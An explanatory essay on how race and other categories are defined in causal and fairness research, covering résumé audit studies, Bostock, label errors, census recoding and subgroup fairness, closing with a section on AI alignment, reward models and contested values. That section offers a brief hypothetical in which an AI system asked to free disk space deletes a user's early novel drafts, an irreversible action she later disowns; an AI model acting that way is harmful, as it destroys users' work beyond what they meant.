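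The experiment measures the second line, which averages 3.2 percentage points (9.65 minus 6.45) over all the names. If the equation holds, this is also the effect of race on callbacks for these jobs.

Modularity now has to hold only within each model. A single model with both colour and shade would violate it, because nobody can make an object blue while keeping it crimson. A model with both race and name has the same defect if names are part of race. But the coarse model contains only race and the callback, so it has no parts of race to hold fixed. The detailed model contains the name, the university and the work history, and a researcher can change the name there without changing the university. An employer may well think differently of a university when the applicant is called Jamal, but the equation for callbacks can represent this by letting the effect of the university depend on the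 name. Changing race still requires changing at least one of its parts, which is harmless because race in the coarse model is a summary of those parts.

The mapping has to exclude the callback. Mossé and colleagues argue that the callback decision has not yet been made when the résumé arrives, so it can't already be part of the applicant's race. This is their reply to a critic who might say that being turned down for interviews is part of what it is to be Black in the United States.

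Kohler-Hausmann also argued that an experiment might change the category itself. If researchers sent employers in a city a large number of applications under the name Jamal, employers might revise their ideas of who has that name, and the mapping from names to race would change. Mossé and colleagues accept this, but think researchers can usually ignore it in a small experiment. Researchers would have to account for it when predicting the effects of a major policy.

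### Does every route to "Black" have the same effect?

The equation depends on causal consistency, but there are many ways to change the race a résumé suggests. Researchers could replace Harvard with Howard, a historically Black university, instead of replacing Greg with Jamal. Suppose an employer calls back 20 percent of Gregs from Harvard, 16 percent of Jamals from Harvard and 10 percent of Gregs from Howard. If most people with either of the last two résumés are Black, the effect of race is four percentage points when the name changes and ten when the university changes. Some of the ten points may have nothing to do with race, as the employer might prefer Harvard to a mostly white state college too. Bertrand and Mullainathan chose names over membership of minority organisations because they thought such affiliations would convey more than race.

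Even names do not all have the same effect. These are the lowest and highest callback rates that Bertrand and Mullainathan report for individual first names:

| | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| White women's names | Emily, 7.9% | Carrie and Kristen, 13.1% |
| Black women's names | Aisha, 2.2% | Ebony, 9.6% |
| White men's names | Todd, 5.9% | Brad, 15.9% |
| Black men's names | Rasheed, 3.0% | Jermaine, 9.6% |

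Résumés with the name Ebony had a higher callback rate than those with the name Emily. Replacing Greg (7.8 percent) with Jamal (6.6 percent) lowered the rate by only 1.2 points, while replacing Brad with Rasheed lowered it by 12.9. Much of this variation may be chance, because the researchers used each man's name on only about 70 résumés and each woman's name on about 200. They tested whether all the names within a group had the same effect, and could rule this out in only one of the four groups, the Black women's names. A mapping that gives all nine of those names the same value is therefore not exactly consistent even in the original data.

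Bertrand and Mullainathan's choice of names probably made their results more uniform. *A Constructivist Perspective on Empirical Discrimination Research* (Rose 2022) cites a study by Michael Gaddis of two names, Bria and Tamika. Birth records show that about 80 percent of children with either name are Black, but mothers who had been to college were far more likely to name a daughter Bria than mothers who had not. Close to 90 percent of Gaddis's respondents thought Tamika was Black, but fewer than 30 percent thought Bria was. Bertrand and Mullainathan's check would have excluded a name like Bria. Excluding such names gave them a clear signal of race, but they acknowledge that their results do not represent the average African American, who may not have such a distinctive name.

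Rose also suggests that the racial contrast between an Emily and a Latisha may be weaker if both have top mathematics degrees from Harvard. But at least for the clerical and sales jobs in the résumé experiment, the gap in callbacks was wider for stronger résumés (4.1 percentage points) than for weaker ones (2.3). Still, if the size of the effect depends on the rest of the résumé, "the effect of race" again needs a rule for averaging across résumés.

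Mossé and colleagues concede most of this. They consider it largely an empirical question whether race groups people's attributes in a way that explains how others treat them, and they leave open whether any plausible mapping would be even roughly consistent across contexts. *Causal Agnosticism about Race* concludes that we may reasonably withhold judgment on whether race is a cause, since race often violates the conditions for inferring causes. For example, comparable people must exist in every group, but if race and class are closely correlated, researchers may struggle to find many Black and white applicants with the same résumé.

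Race is one of many variables with multiple routes to the same change. Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016), in an *Authors' Reply* to other epidemiologists, argue that an hour of exercise a day is no better defined as an intervention than a change in race, because different kinds of exercise affect the body differently. Epidemiologists still study exercise, but they have to say which kind they mean, and a researcher who reports an effect of race should be equally specific.

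### Why the choice is partly a moral one

A researcher who averages over different routes has to give each one a weight, and Mossé and colleagues say the weights should reflect what makes discrimination matter. They think the question of how much inconsistency to tolerate is also partly normative.

Even a perfectly consistent mapping wouldn't settle which people to compare. When researchers change only the name on a résumé from Greg to Jamal, they may turn a résumé typical of white applicants into one that few Black applicants have. An auditor can still defend the comparison by arguing that Black and white graduates of the same mostly white school should get the same opportunities. But other comparisons might matter too, so finding no gap between these graduates doesn't show that the employer treats Black applicants fairly.

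Kohler-Hausmann described a test of gender discrimination in which a man and a woman attend interviews in the same dress. She considered it a bad test because an employer reads a dress differently on a man. On the abstraction account, it could be a good test of whether employers treat gender-nonconforming men as well as gender-conforming women. A researcher can accept that clothing is part of gender and deliberately keep it the same, because she thinks these two groups deserve equal treatment. If she had to put both gender and clothing in a single causal model, she would have to pretend they were separate.

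### Two mappings in *Bostock v. Clayton County*

In 2020 the US Supreme Court decided whether an employer who fires a man for being gay discriminates "because of" sex, which Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids. The majority described its test as to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". For an employer who fires anyone attracted to their own sex, the possible outcomes are:

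| | Attracted to men | Attracted to women |
|---|---|---|
| Man | Fired | Keeps his job |
| Woman | Keeps her job | Fired |

The majority compared the gay man with a woman who is attracted to men. She would keep her job, so his sex made the difference and the firing was illegal. The dissenting judges compared him with a woman who is attracted to women. She would also lose her job, so in their view the employer discriminated by sexual orientation, not sex.

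Mossé and colleagues present the dispute as a choice between two mappings. In the dissenters' mapping, gender has two values, man and woman, and sexual orientation is a separate variable that a fair test holds fixed. The employer treats a gay man and a lesbian alike, so gender has no effect. In the other mapping, gender has four values: gender-conforming man, gender-nonconforming man, gender-conforming woman and gender-nonconforming woman. This mapping counts having a same-sex partner as a form of nonconformity, so sexual orientation is part of gender. The test can then compare the gay man with a straight man, who keeps his job, so gender has an effect. The majority reached the same verdict by different reasoning, because it treated sex as biological.

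Causal consistency does not settle which mapping to use. Mossé and colleagues suggest that it might favour the four values, because a single category of "men" combines gay and straight men, whom the employer treats very differently. But the dissenters can avoid this problem by adding sexual orientation to the coarse model as a second variable. Their model then predicts every outcome in the table, as the four-value model does, and no further facts about this employer could decide between them. The choice depends on whether the expectation that men should be attracted to women is part of gender, and whether a law against sex discrimination should protect people who don't meet it.

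### If the category itself were different

Some critics say discrimination claims do not rest on causal explanations at all. Robin Dembroff, Kohler-Hausmann and Elise Sugarman give the example of a girl called Oona, who isn't allowed to watch *Game of Thrones* "because she is a child". They think this explanation refers to the norms attached to childhood, not to Oona's age.

Mossé and colleagues think this explanation could involve either of two causal comparisons. We could ask whether Oona would be allowed to watch if she were an adult, with the changes in her social relations that adulthood normally brings. Or we could ask whether she would be allowed to watch if childhood were different, so that parents did not supervise what children see. The second comparison keeps Oona a child but changes the mapping that defines what being a child involves. For race, they call the first version attribute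 discrimination and the second norm discrimination.

The difference affects the verdict on the second invented lender, which approved fewer applicants from the poor district but treated Black and white applicants alike within each district. A test that changes an applicant's race and holds the district fixed finds no discrimination. But on Hu's thick account, living in such a district can be part of being Black in that country. If being Black did not involve this, some of the refused applicants would have lived elsewhere and got their loans, which is the condition for norm discrimination. The formal framework can express this comparison, but no résumé experiment can estimate it, because a researcher would have to predict how a society with different racial norms would work.

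### Rejecting the premise

Someone who denies that names, schools and social position are part of race can keep a single causal model. A thin constructionist, for instance, can draw one arrow from race to a person's name and another from the name to the callback without violating modularity.

Others hold that there are biological races. Hardimon (2022), in *Why Social Constructionists Should Embrace Minimalist Race*, defines a minimalist race as a group of people who differ from other groups in patterns of visible physical features, share an ancestry peculiar to them, and come from a distinctive geographic location. His list includes sub-Saharan Africans, Western Eurasians, East Asians and Amerindians, and very likely Aboriginal Australians. The definition does not include character or intelligence and does not rank the groups. Hardimon accepts that the boundaries between races are blurry,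 that larger races can contain smaller ones, and that the number of races depends on how finely we choose to divide people.

Hardimon argues that constructionists need such groups too. If all human beings had always had the Dalai Lama's skin colour, nose and head shape, it is hard to see how any society could have started to construct races. But this shows at most that race as a practice needs some visible differences to get started. Hardimon acknowledges that not every constructed race corresponds to a biological one. In the nineteenth century, British and American society treated the Irish as less than fully white, though they weren't a distinct minimalist race.

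Quayshawn Spencer has defended a related view. As Mossé and colleagues describe it, races are human continental populations, which are genetic clusters that may overlap and are useful in population genetics. Hardimon says the groups on his list are what Spencer means by "human continental populations." Spencer later adopted a pluralist position, which accepts several notions of race.

These biological accounts do not help much with the résumé experiment. Hardimon agrees that "Black" and "white" in North America are social constructions, and that no biological concept can determine who belongs to them. These are the categories employers had in mind when they read the names. Even if a biological account avoids the modularity problem for race, the problem remains for gender, religion and any other protected category that is at least partly social.

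But the abstraction framework doesn't require a constructionist theory. A thin constructionist who wants to combine the effects of skin colour, ancestry and accent into one measure of discrimination still needs the combination to be roughly consistent, or the total will misrepresent the separate effects. Mossé and colleagues suggest that she could call the coarse variable "racialization" instead of race.

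### What a researcher has to defend

If Mossé and colleagues are right, the social construction of race does not by itself make the effects of race ill-defined. A critic who thinks these effects are ill-defined has to show either that no mapping is even roughly consistent or that race can't be defined in terms of more detailed attributes. For example, race, class and gender might each partly constitute the others, with no more basic attributes to define them. Mossé and colleagues set this possibility aside without refuting it.

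The remaining part of the constitutive critique is a demand that researchers state and defend their mapping. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make a similar demand in their 2024 paper, where they criticize studies that adjust for criminal record and socioeconomic status to isolate the effect of perceived race. A researcher who does this may believe that people form no impression of these things when they perceive race, which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann find implausible. Otherwise, she is removing part of the effect of race, presumably because she thinks a decision-maker may fairly act on that part. Researchers can state either position in terms of a mapping, so that readers can dispute it.

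Nobody in this debate has yet written out a full mapping for race. Mossé and colleagues' diagram includes a few attributes, such as appearance, name and education, and leaves the rest open. *Perceptions of Race in the Labor Market* (St'Anna, Sardoschau and Schmeisser, 2026) comes closest. It uses data to estimate a "race function" that describes how employers in Brazil turn skin tone, self-identification, education and work history into a racial category. Among workers with the same skin tone, employers were substantially more likely to see university graduates as white. A thick constructionist could take this as evidence that education is part of race there, while a thin constructionist could say that a degree only influences what employers think they see. The estimate fits both views, so a researcher who uses it as a mapping still has to argue that perceived race is the right thing to measure.

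Some studies can meet the demand more easily than others. Bertrand and Mullainathan supported their link between names and race with birth records and a survey, and few people would deny that equally qualified applicants deserve the same chance of an interview. Gaebler and colleagues' comparison of prosecutors' charging decisions is harder to defend, because critics dispute whether people with the same arrest record deserve the same treatment.

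## How much the results change when the categories change

The demand that researchers defend their categories matters in practice mainly when another reasonable choice would change an audit's result. The result can change because an auditor merges groups that fare differently, because some people are mislabeled, or because an applicant's own answer, an observer's judgment and a statistical estimate give different labels for the same person.

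### Merging groups

Suppose a lender approves 120 of 200 applicants in group A and 120 of 200 in group B. Both approval rates are 60 percent, so demographic parity holds. But B combines two smaller groups of 100 people each, and the lender approves 80 people in one and 40 in the other. An audit that compares only A with B would miss this 40-point gap within B. This could happen with a category as broad as "Asian".

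Merging groups can't make the largest gap larger, because a merged group's approval rate is a weighted average of the rates of its parts and so lies between them. But redrawing the boundary between two groups can create a gap. If the auditor moved the less successful half of B into A, A's rate would be 53 percent (160 of 300) and B's would be 80 percent, a gap of 27 points where there was none in the first audit.

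*Mind the Gaps* (2025) audits a model that predicts which place a person will visit next, and shows the effect of merging small areas into larger ones. The researchers estimated accuracy for each racial group twice, using the populations of ZIP code areas and then of counties. With ZIP code areas, accuracy was 39.0 percent for white users and 33.5 percent for Black users. With counties, it was 38.3 and 35.1 percent. The order of the four groups stayed the same, but the sum of the gaps between all pairs of groups fell by about 40 percent, from 0.174 to 0.102, because a county's average hides the differences between its neighbourhoods.

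### Labels that are wrong at random

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 loan applicants, with true approval rates of 60 and 40 percent, and a random 20 percent of each group are mislabelled as the other. The people labelled A are then 800 members of A, 480 of whom got loans, and 200 members of B, 80 of whom did. Their approval rate is 56 percent. The same calculation gives 44 percent for the people labelled B, so the measured gap is 12 points instead of 20.

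If a and b are the true rates and e is the share of each group with the wrong label, the measured gap is

$$[(1-e)a + eb] - [(1-e)b + ea] = (1-2e)(a-b)$$

When the group labels have an error rate e of 0.2, the measured gap is 0.6 of its true size. When e is 0.5, the labels contain no information and the measured gap is zero. An auditor who knows e can recover the true gap by dividing the measured gap by 1 − 2e.

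Errors in the group labels can turn a fail into a pass under the four-fifths rule, which requires a ratio of at least 0.8. The true rates give a ratio of 0.67, which fails. With 20 percent of the labels wrong, the ratio is 0.79, which narrowly fails. With 25 percent wrong, the rates are 55 and 45 percent and the ratio is 0.82, which passes.

The factor 1 − 2e holds only for groups of equal size, and random errors shrink the measured gap more when one group is small. If A has 900 members and B has 100, the same 20 percent error rate means that the people labelled B include 180 members of A and only 80 members of B. The measured gap is then less than 6 points. In general, the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by the difference between A's share of the people labelled A and its share of the people labelled B, which here is 0.97 − 0.69 = 0.28.

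### Errors related to the outcome

The correction also fails if the errors depend on who got a loan. Take the two groups of 1,000 again and suppose that 200 members of A have the label B, while everyone in B has the right label:

| Members of A with the wrong label | Approval rate, label A | Approval rate, label B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 at random | 60% (480 of 800) | 43% (520 of 1,200) | 17 points |
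| 200 whom the lender refused | 75% (600 of 800) | 33% (400 of 1,200) | 42 points |
| 200 whom the lender approved | 50% (400 of 800) | 50% (600 of 1,200) | 0 points |

The error rate is the same in every row, so an auditor could not use it to tell whether the true gap of 20 points had doubled or vanished.

*Unwarranted Disparity in High-Stakes Decisions* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2024), a study of child protection in Michigan, found errors that seem to be of this kind. It compared the race that investigators recorded for a child with the self-reported race in the child's school records. The study examined how often investigators place Black and white children in foster care when the children have the same potential for future maltreatment at home. Nobody can observe what would have happened at home to a child who was removed. But cases go to investigators by rotation, and some investigators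 leave nearly all children at home, so the researchers could use those investigators' cases to estimate the risk.

The investigators had recorded a different race for about 9 percent of the white children and 11 percent of the Black children. (Baron and colleagues give 8 to 9 percent in a later version.) They had recorded most of these children as multiracial or "other", so a study that compared only Black and white children would have left them out. The misclassified children also seemed to have a lower risk of future maltreatment. The researchers estimate that the misclassification hid about 24 percent of the disparity in foster care placements.

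Random errors would probably have hidden less of the disparity. Leaving out children at random doesn't change the expected gap, and only a minority of the errors could have swapped Black and white children. The investigators' labels therefore seem to be related to their decisions or to the circumstances behind them. Most of the disparity was still visible with those labels. As with the model that predicts people's movements, the gap changed in size but not in direction.

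Baron and colleagues do not assume that the school records contain a child's true race. If an investigator treats children worse because she thinks they are Black, her label may reflect what she perceived better than the school records do. But she usually records it after interviewing the family, when her impressions of them may influence both the label and her recommendation.

### Who supplies the label

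Even without clerical errors, different sources of race data can rank groups differently. Suppose 100 loan applicants describe themselves as Native American. The lender's staff see 60 of them as white and approve 45, and see the other 40 as Native American and approve 16. An estimate from surnames and addresses labels 40 people Native American. The staff also see 20 of these people as Native American (8 approved), and the other 20 are their white neighbours (12 approved). The lender also approves 50 of 100 Black applicants, whom all the sources identify as Black. The Native American approval rate is therefore 61% by self-description, 40% by staff perception and 50% by the estimate, compared with 50% for Black applicants.

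| Source of the label | Native American applicants approved | Black applicants approved |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 61% (61 of 100) | 50% |
| Staff's perception | 40% (16 of 40) | 50% |
| Estimate | 50% (20 of 40) | 50% |

Native American applicants do better than Black applicants when race is self-reported, worse when it is based on the staff's perceptions, and equally well when it is estimated. The first comparison measures how people with a certain identity fare, and the second measures how the lender treats people it sees in a certain way. The estimate measures neither, because half of the people it labels Native American are white.

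*A Roadmap for Inequality Research* (Williams-Baron and Saperstein, 2026) tested how much the source of data on race matters in a US survey of 12,686 people that began in 1979. The survey has four records of each person's race: a variable from a 1978 screening interview, the person's own answers in 1979 and in 2002, and interviewers' impressions from 17 rounds of the survey. Williams-Baron and Saperstein used these records to construct 29 versions of race, then used each version to predict wages, salary, unemployment, depression and school discipline, separately for women and men. The version that fitted the data best varied by outcome and by gender.

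The screening variable did not come first in any comparison, although the survey's guide recommends it and every download includes it by default. It sorts people into Black, Hispanic and everyone else, based on a mix of observation, the father's race, the language spoken at home and the family's surname. Interviewers had instructions to code Filipinos as Hispanic. Many researchers rename the third group "White", although some of its members are not White.

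A good fit doesn't make a label valid, and Williams-Baron and Saperstein warn against choosing a measure by fit alone. If interviewers are more likely to see poor people as Black, for example, their impressions will predict wages well partly because they already reflect income. The study is better evidence that the choice of label affects results than that any particular label is right.

### When the census changes its categories

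The official categories can also change the results. The share of Americans whom the census counted as multiracial rose from 2.9 percent in 2010 to 10.2 percent in 2020. Starr and Pao (2024) argue in *The Multiracial Complication* that this increase came largely from new methods. The Census Bureau's American Community Survey had put the share at 3.4 percent in 2019.

The 2020 US census was the first to ask people who ticked "white" or "Black" to list their origins too. An algorithm added another race if it did not associate one of these origins with the box a person had ticked. Someone who ticked only "white" was counted as white and "some other race" if they wrote "Argentina", and as white and Black if they wrote "South Africa".

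The age pattern supports this explanation. The count rose by almost 700 percent among people aged 65 and over, and by less among younger people. If the cause had been more children with parents of different races, or a new willingness to identify as multiracial, the count should have risen fastest among the young. In the American Community Survey, which also adopted the new methods, the number of Hispanic people recorded as white alone fell by about two thirds between 2019 and 2021, while the number recorded as white and some other race rose about eightfold. Starr and Pao cannot say exactly how many people the algorithm reclassified, because the bureau has not published what the counts would have been under the old procedure.

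Recoding on this scale could easily affect a fairness metric. Suppose a lender has 900 applicants coded as white. It approves 60 percent of the 600 who are not Hispanic and 45 percent of the 300 who are, so the overall white approval rate is 55 percent. If new coding moves 200 of the Hispanic applicants, also approved at a rate of 45 percent, into a multiracial group, the white rate rises to about 58 percent. If the lender approves 50 percent of Black applicants, the gap between white and Black applicants grows from 5 points to about 8, even though the lender's decisions have not changed.

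The recoding could also affect civil rights enforcement, where the federal government counts people who are white and one minority race as members of that minority. Starr and Pao point out that a white immigrant from South Africa who ticked only "white" could therefore be counted as Black. They want the bureau to stop overriding people's answers in this way, because ancestry and identity are different.

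The 2024 revision of the federal categories may change the results again, because it merges the questions about race and Hispanic origin. In a 2015 test of a merged question, which Starr and Pao describe, about 70 percent of Hispanic respondents chose only "Hispanic", and 19 percent identified as white alone, compared with about half when the questions were separate. The size of the multiracial group then depends on whether choosing "Hispanic" and "white" counts as two categories. If it does, about 30 percent of Hispanic people belong to the group, but if only the traditional races count, 5.5 percent do.

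Agencies may never use the new categories widely. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB, 2025) confirmed that the revision remained in effect but extended the March 2029 deadline for adopting it. The deadline is now September 28, 2029, according to NT Lakis' *OMB Delays Agencies Race and Ethnicity Action Plans to March 2027*. OMB (2026) also gave agencies another year, until March 28, 2027, to submit their plans. In December 2025, New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) carried the first public confirmation that Trump officials were considering not using the new categories. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* reports that the Census Bureau has since dropped its plan to use them in the 2027 American Community Survey.

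The 2030 census may not ask about race. In September 2026, the Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) proposed to restrict demographic questions and called race "immaterial" to the count. According to NPR's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026), the plan will probably face legal challenges. The dispute was still open when Contreras (2026) reported on it on November 1 in *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline*.

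Companies that use census tables for imputation would be affected. Osoba and colleagues report that LinkedIn's estimates still use tables from the 2010 census. Those tables predate the new coding but become less accurate as people move. If the 2030 census omits race, later audits will have to use even older tables or smaller surveys.

### Labels on faces

Face datasets share no official standard for assigning race, even when their categories have the same names. In *One Label, One Billion Faces* (2021), Zaid Khan and Yun Fu trained classifiers on several datasets with nominally equivalent racial categories, so that each classifier learned how one dataset assigned race. They found that the datasets' systems differed substantially and that some categories were less consistent than others. Two audits of the same face recognition program could therefore report different error rates for "Asian"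 faces partly because their datasets apply that label differently.

Later projects have not removed the disagreement. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) describes a model that labels people in a very large image collection by perceived race. The model matched 87.4 percent of the test labels. But the researchers built their labelled set from images on which several models and a search keyword agreed, so ambiguous faces are probably rarer in it than in the whole collection. They also report low agreement among human annotators, so it is unclear what a perfect score would mean.

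Researchers sometimes merge categories when annotators can't agree on them. In *Fairness is in the details* (2025), three people sorted faces by skin type. They rarely all agreed on types III and IV, so the researchers combined the two. This avoids unreliable labels, but an audit with the merged category can't detect whether a program treats the two skin types differently.

*When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) examines how often fairness metrics conflict, then repeats the analysis with people grouped in other ways. One of its face datasets has no demographic labels, so the researchers constructed substitute groups. Such groups can show how sensitive the metrics are to grouping, but not whether a program is unfair to people of any race or gender.

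### Testing many groups at once

Computer scientists have proposed testing many overlapping groups instead of choosing a single set of categories. Suppose a lender has equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women as applicants. It approves 80 percent of the Black men and white women but only 40 percent of the Black women and white men. The approval rate is 60 percent for each race and for each gender, so separate audits by race and by gender show no disparity. According to Grazioso and colleagues, Michael Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to get a desired result.

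Kearns and colleagues respond with subgroup fairness, which sets a limit for every group g in a large collection. If Ŷ = 1 now stands for approval, the version for demographic parity is

$$\Pr(g) \times \left|\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid g) - \Pr(\hat{Y}=1)\right| \le \gamma$$

Here Pr(g) is the group's share of all applicants, and γ is the largest violation the auditor will accept. Black women make up a quarter of the applicants and their approval rate is 20 points below average, so their violation is 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05. The collection can include every combination of the recorded attributes. Ten yes-or-no attributes, each of which a group may require, exclude or ignore, give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations.

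Multicalibration, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, applies the same idea to calibration. For every group g in the collection and every score s, the actual risk should be close to the score:

$$\left|\Pr(Y=1 \mid S=s,\, g) - s\right| \le \alpha$$

Suppose a lender predicts a 30 percent risk of default for 100 men and 100 women, and 30 people of each gender default. The score is calibrated for both genders. But if 25 of 50 rural women and 5 of 50 urban women default, the score is 20 points too low for the rural women and 20 points too high for the urban women. The algorithm for multicalibration searches for a group and score with an error larger than a chosen tolerance, α, shifts those people's scores by the size of the error, and repeats the search. In this case it would raise the rural women's scores to 50 percent and lower the urban women's to 10 percent. Each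 shift improves the overall accuracy of the scores by at least a minimum amount, so the process must eventually stop.

These methods address part of the constructionist critique, because an auditor who uses them doesn't have to claim that any one grouping is natural or correct. But someone still has to choose which attributes to record. Multicalibration is also a form of calibration, so it can conflict with equalized odds for the reason Chouldechova gave, and an auditor who adds categories still has to choose which metric to use.

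Outcomes can be merged as well as groups, so Grazioso and colleagues propose metrics for decisions with more than two outcomes, such as several credit tiers. The metric is the largest gap between any two groups for any single outcome. They tested it on a dataset of American adults, using a model that sorted people into three classes by income and education. The share of people placed in the low-income, high-education class differed by 32 percentage points between the sexes. An auditor who checked only whether the model put people in the low-income, low-education class would have found a gap of 5 points. In their experiments, yes-or-no checks of this kind understated gaps by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

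Some of this understatement follows from the definition, because one class's gap can't exceed the largest gap across all classes. An auditor who ran the yes-or-no check on all three classes and kept the largest result would also have found a 32-point gap. For demographic parity, the main lesson is to check every class. But merging outcomes can also exaggerate a gap. In data on university students, the gap in overall accuracy was 0.24 with three outcomes (dropped out, enrolled or graduated), but 0.40 for a model trained only to separate enrolled students from the rest.

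### Small groups and unrecorded ones

Finer categories leave fewer people in each group. Suppose an auditor divides 3,000 applicants by six races, two genders and five age bands, making 60 groups of 50 people. Even if every applicant has the same 50 percent chance of approval, the highest and lowest group approval rates will typically differ by more than 30 percentage points. A metric based on the largest gap will therefore often be high by chance.

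The student data suggest that this is a problem in practice. With groups defined by both gender and international status, the three-outcome metric for demographic parity averaged 0.48 over ten test samples, while the gaps for the separate outcomes averaged only 0.39, 0.27 and 0.41. The metric takes the largest gap in each sample, so its average can exceed all three only if the outcome with the largest gap changed from sample to sample. Part of the 0.48 is therefore probably noise.

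Kearns and colleagues reduce this problem by weighting each violation by the group's size, as in the formula above, but the weights also allow serious harm to small groups. If a lender with an average approval rate of 60 percent refuses every member of a group that makes up 1 percent of applicants, the violation is 0.01 × 0.60 = 0.006, which a limit of γ = 0.01 would permit.

Another option is to borrow data from elsewhere. *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups* (2023) tests a COVID-19 risk model using data from 8,449 additional patients in the same health system. The patients gave 8 answers about their race and 48 about their ethnicity, but the researchers still had too few people to divide them by both race and Hispanic ethnicity.

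Training with more detailed labels doesn't always help to reduce a gap either. *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* (2022) compares algorithms trained with Asian and Pacific Islander people labeled as one group, as two groups, or as more than ten, such as Hmong, Cambodian and Asian Indian. The researchers always measured gaps between the most detailed groups, yet training with those groups did not always produce the smallest gaps. An auditor may therefore need more detailed labels than the algorithm's developer does.

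No subgroup test can find a gap between groups that the data don't distinguish. If the lender in the first example had not recorded which half of B each applicant belonged to, and nothing else in its data differed between the halves, the auditor would miss the 40-point gap however many combinations they checked.

Sometimes researchers can find such groups in richer data. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) describes a search for groups of medical images on which a model for detecting an enlarged heart does unusually well or badly. Across 15 such groups, the share of actual cases that the model detected ranged from 10 to 98 percent. In the group with the 98 percent detection rate, the model flagged nearly everyone, including about 98 percent of the people without the condition. Among the groups that the researchers defined with recorded information,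 one with a particular imaging angle showed the largest disparities, and the model's detection rate was 12 percentage points higher for that group than for the other images.

A search for extreme groups will find some by chance, so the researchers also tested for statistical significance. The detection rate differed significantly in 7 of the 15 groups. But a group found by a search has no name, so an auditor may know which images the model gets wrong without knowing what the patients have in common.

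## Two general answers on whether the lesson carries over to alignment

Alignment researchers also turn contested concepts into columns of data. To train a chatbot to give answers people approve of, a company typically shows paid raters two answers to the same question and records which one they prefer. These preferences stand in for what people value, as a column of labels stands in for race. Some critics conclude that alignment research is repeating the mistake they find in fairness metrics. Other researchers think that some concepts are stable enough to define mathematically, and that trying to define a confused concept is a good way to find the confusion.

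### What alignment papers say about values

The most detailed evidence for the critics comes from *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026). Its lead author, Andrew Smart, also co-wrote Hanna and colleagues' paper on race in fairness research. The team had two people answer the same list of questions about each of 94 papers on "value alignment".

| | Share of papers | How often annotators agreed |
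|---|---|---|
| Did not define or describe values | 79% | 75% |
| Treated values as measurable | 90% | 89% |
| Let preferences stand in for values | 82% | 86% |
| Did not say whose values they meant | 91% | 80% |
| Relied on maximizing a single number (utility) | 87% | 84% |
| Treated values as static | 53% | 51% |

Many alignment papers used "values", "preferences" and "intentions" interchangeably, and only 3 percent described values in the context of a particular society. These results resemble those of Chien and colleagues, who found that nearly 90 percent of fairness papers did not define labels such as race.

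The usual mathematics shows what this can leave out. A program called a reward model gives each answer a score, r, and researchers adjust the scores until they fit the raters' choices. Under the common Bradley–Terry formula,

$$\Pr(\text{a rater prefers } a \text{ to } b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}$$

If raters choose answer a over answer b 60 percent of the time, a's score ends up 0.41 higher than b's, because ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. The gap is the same whether every rater was undecided and leaned slightly towards a, or the question was about abortion and 60 percent of the raters would always choose a while the other 40 percent would always choose b. In both cases, a chatbot trained only to maximize the score will give everyone answer a.

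Smart and colleagues trace this approach to the theory of revealed preference, which economists use to infer what people value from what they choose. They also describe a trend towards "alignment without humans", in which researchers replace human raters with language models because people are slow, expensive or unreliable. This resembles imputing race from surnames, in that the estimates may be accurate on average but nobody asks the people concerned.

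### How much the count can show

The way the sample was chosen favours the critics' conclusion. Smart and colleagues started from four well-known papers about training models on human preferences, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept the 94 that dealt seriously with values. Papers found this way were likely to measure preferences and maximize a reward. The team acknowledges this for utility maximization, which is built into the training method. The sample also doesn't cover the past two years.

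Some of the answers are unreliable too. Cohen's kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. It was 0.54 for whether a paper treated values as measurable, but only 0.22 for whether it defined them and 0.13 for whether it treated them as static, so the 53 percent figure for static values means very little. The figures on raters also conflict. Smart and colleagues say that 29 of the 94 papers gave the number of raters, and that 77 percent of the papers with human raters did not. If those 29 papers were the other 23 percent, about 126 papers would have had human raters, which is more than the whole sample.

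The annotators disagreed for a familiar reason, which is that the team had to reduce each paper's view to one of a few fixed answers in order to count theories of value. The team acknowledges that the questions are hard to reduce this way, but it doesn't conclude that counting is pointless or reject measuring values. It wants researchers to operationalize values in a way that accounts for culture and disagreement, much as Hanna and colleagues wanted to keep the race column and add others.

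Leaving values undefined is sometimes reasonable. Burns and colleagues, whom the review quotes, assume that nobody has to settle what human values are before aligning a superhuman AI researcher well enough to avoid catastrophe. That assumption is reasonable if nearly everyone's values forbid the catastrophe, but it is much less reasonable for a chatbot that discusses abortion. Some researchers do say whose values they mean. Ouyang and colleagues, in one of the four starting papers, state that they aligned GPT-3 mostly with the preferences of their own labelers and researchers.

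### Intentions that change

Another objection is that alignment presumes stable human intentions. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, points out that nobody can observe an intention directly, and that the word can refer to an instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome the user would have endorsed. Suppose a user asks an AI system to free up space on her computer, and it deletes the early drafts of a novel she has published. The system followed her instruction and achieved her goal, but if she needs a draft next year, she may say that she never intended it to delete them.

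Großmann proposes fixing the target in advance. Otherwise people can call almost any bad result "unintended" afterwards, and nobody can test the claim that a system was misaligned. Großmann gives the example of an AI system that invents the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. This would have been aligned behaviour by the standards of 2000. If transformers later caused severe harm, someone who judged only by results would have to call the same act misaligned.

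A target fixed in advance can still go out of date, and AI systems may help cause this. Großmann calls this "performative target shift". It is close to Hacking's looping effect, in which people change in response to being classified. For example, users of a chatbot that always gives short answers may come to prefer short answers. A later survey would show that the chatbot matches its users' preferences, even though the chatbot helped create them.

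Even removing bias depends on contested choices. Großmann describes a method for language software that removes the association between "receptionist" and "female" but keeps the one between "queen" and "female". Someone had to decide that the first association is a stereotype and that the second is part of the word's meaning.

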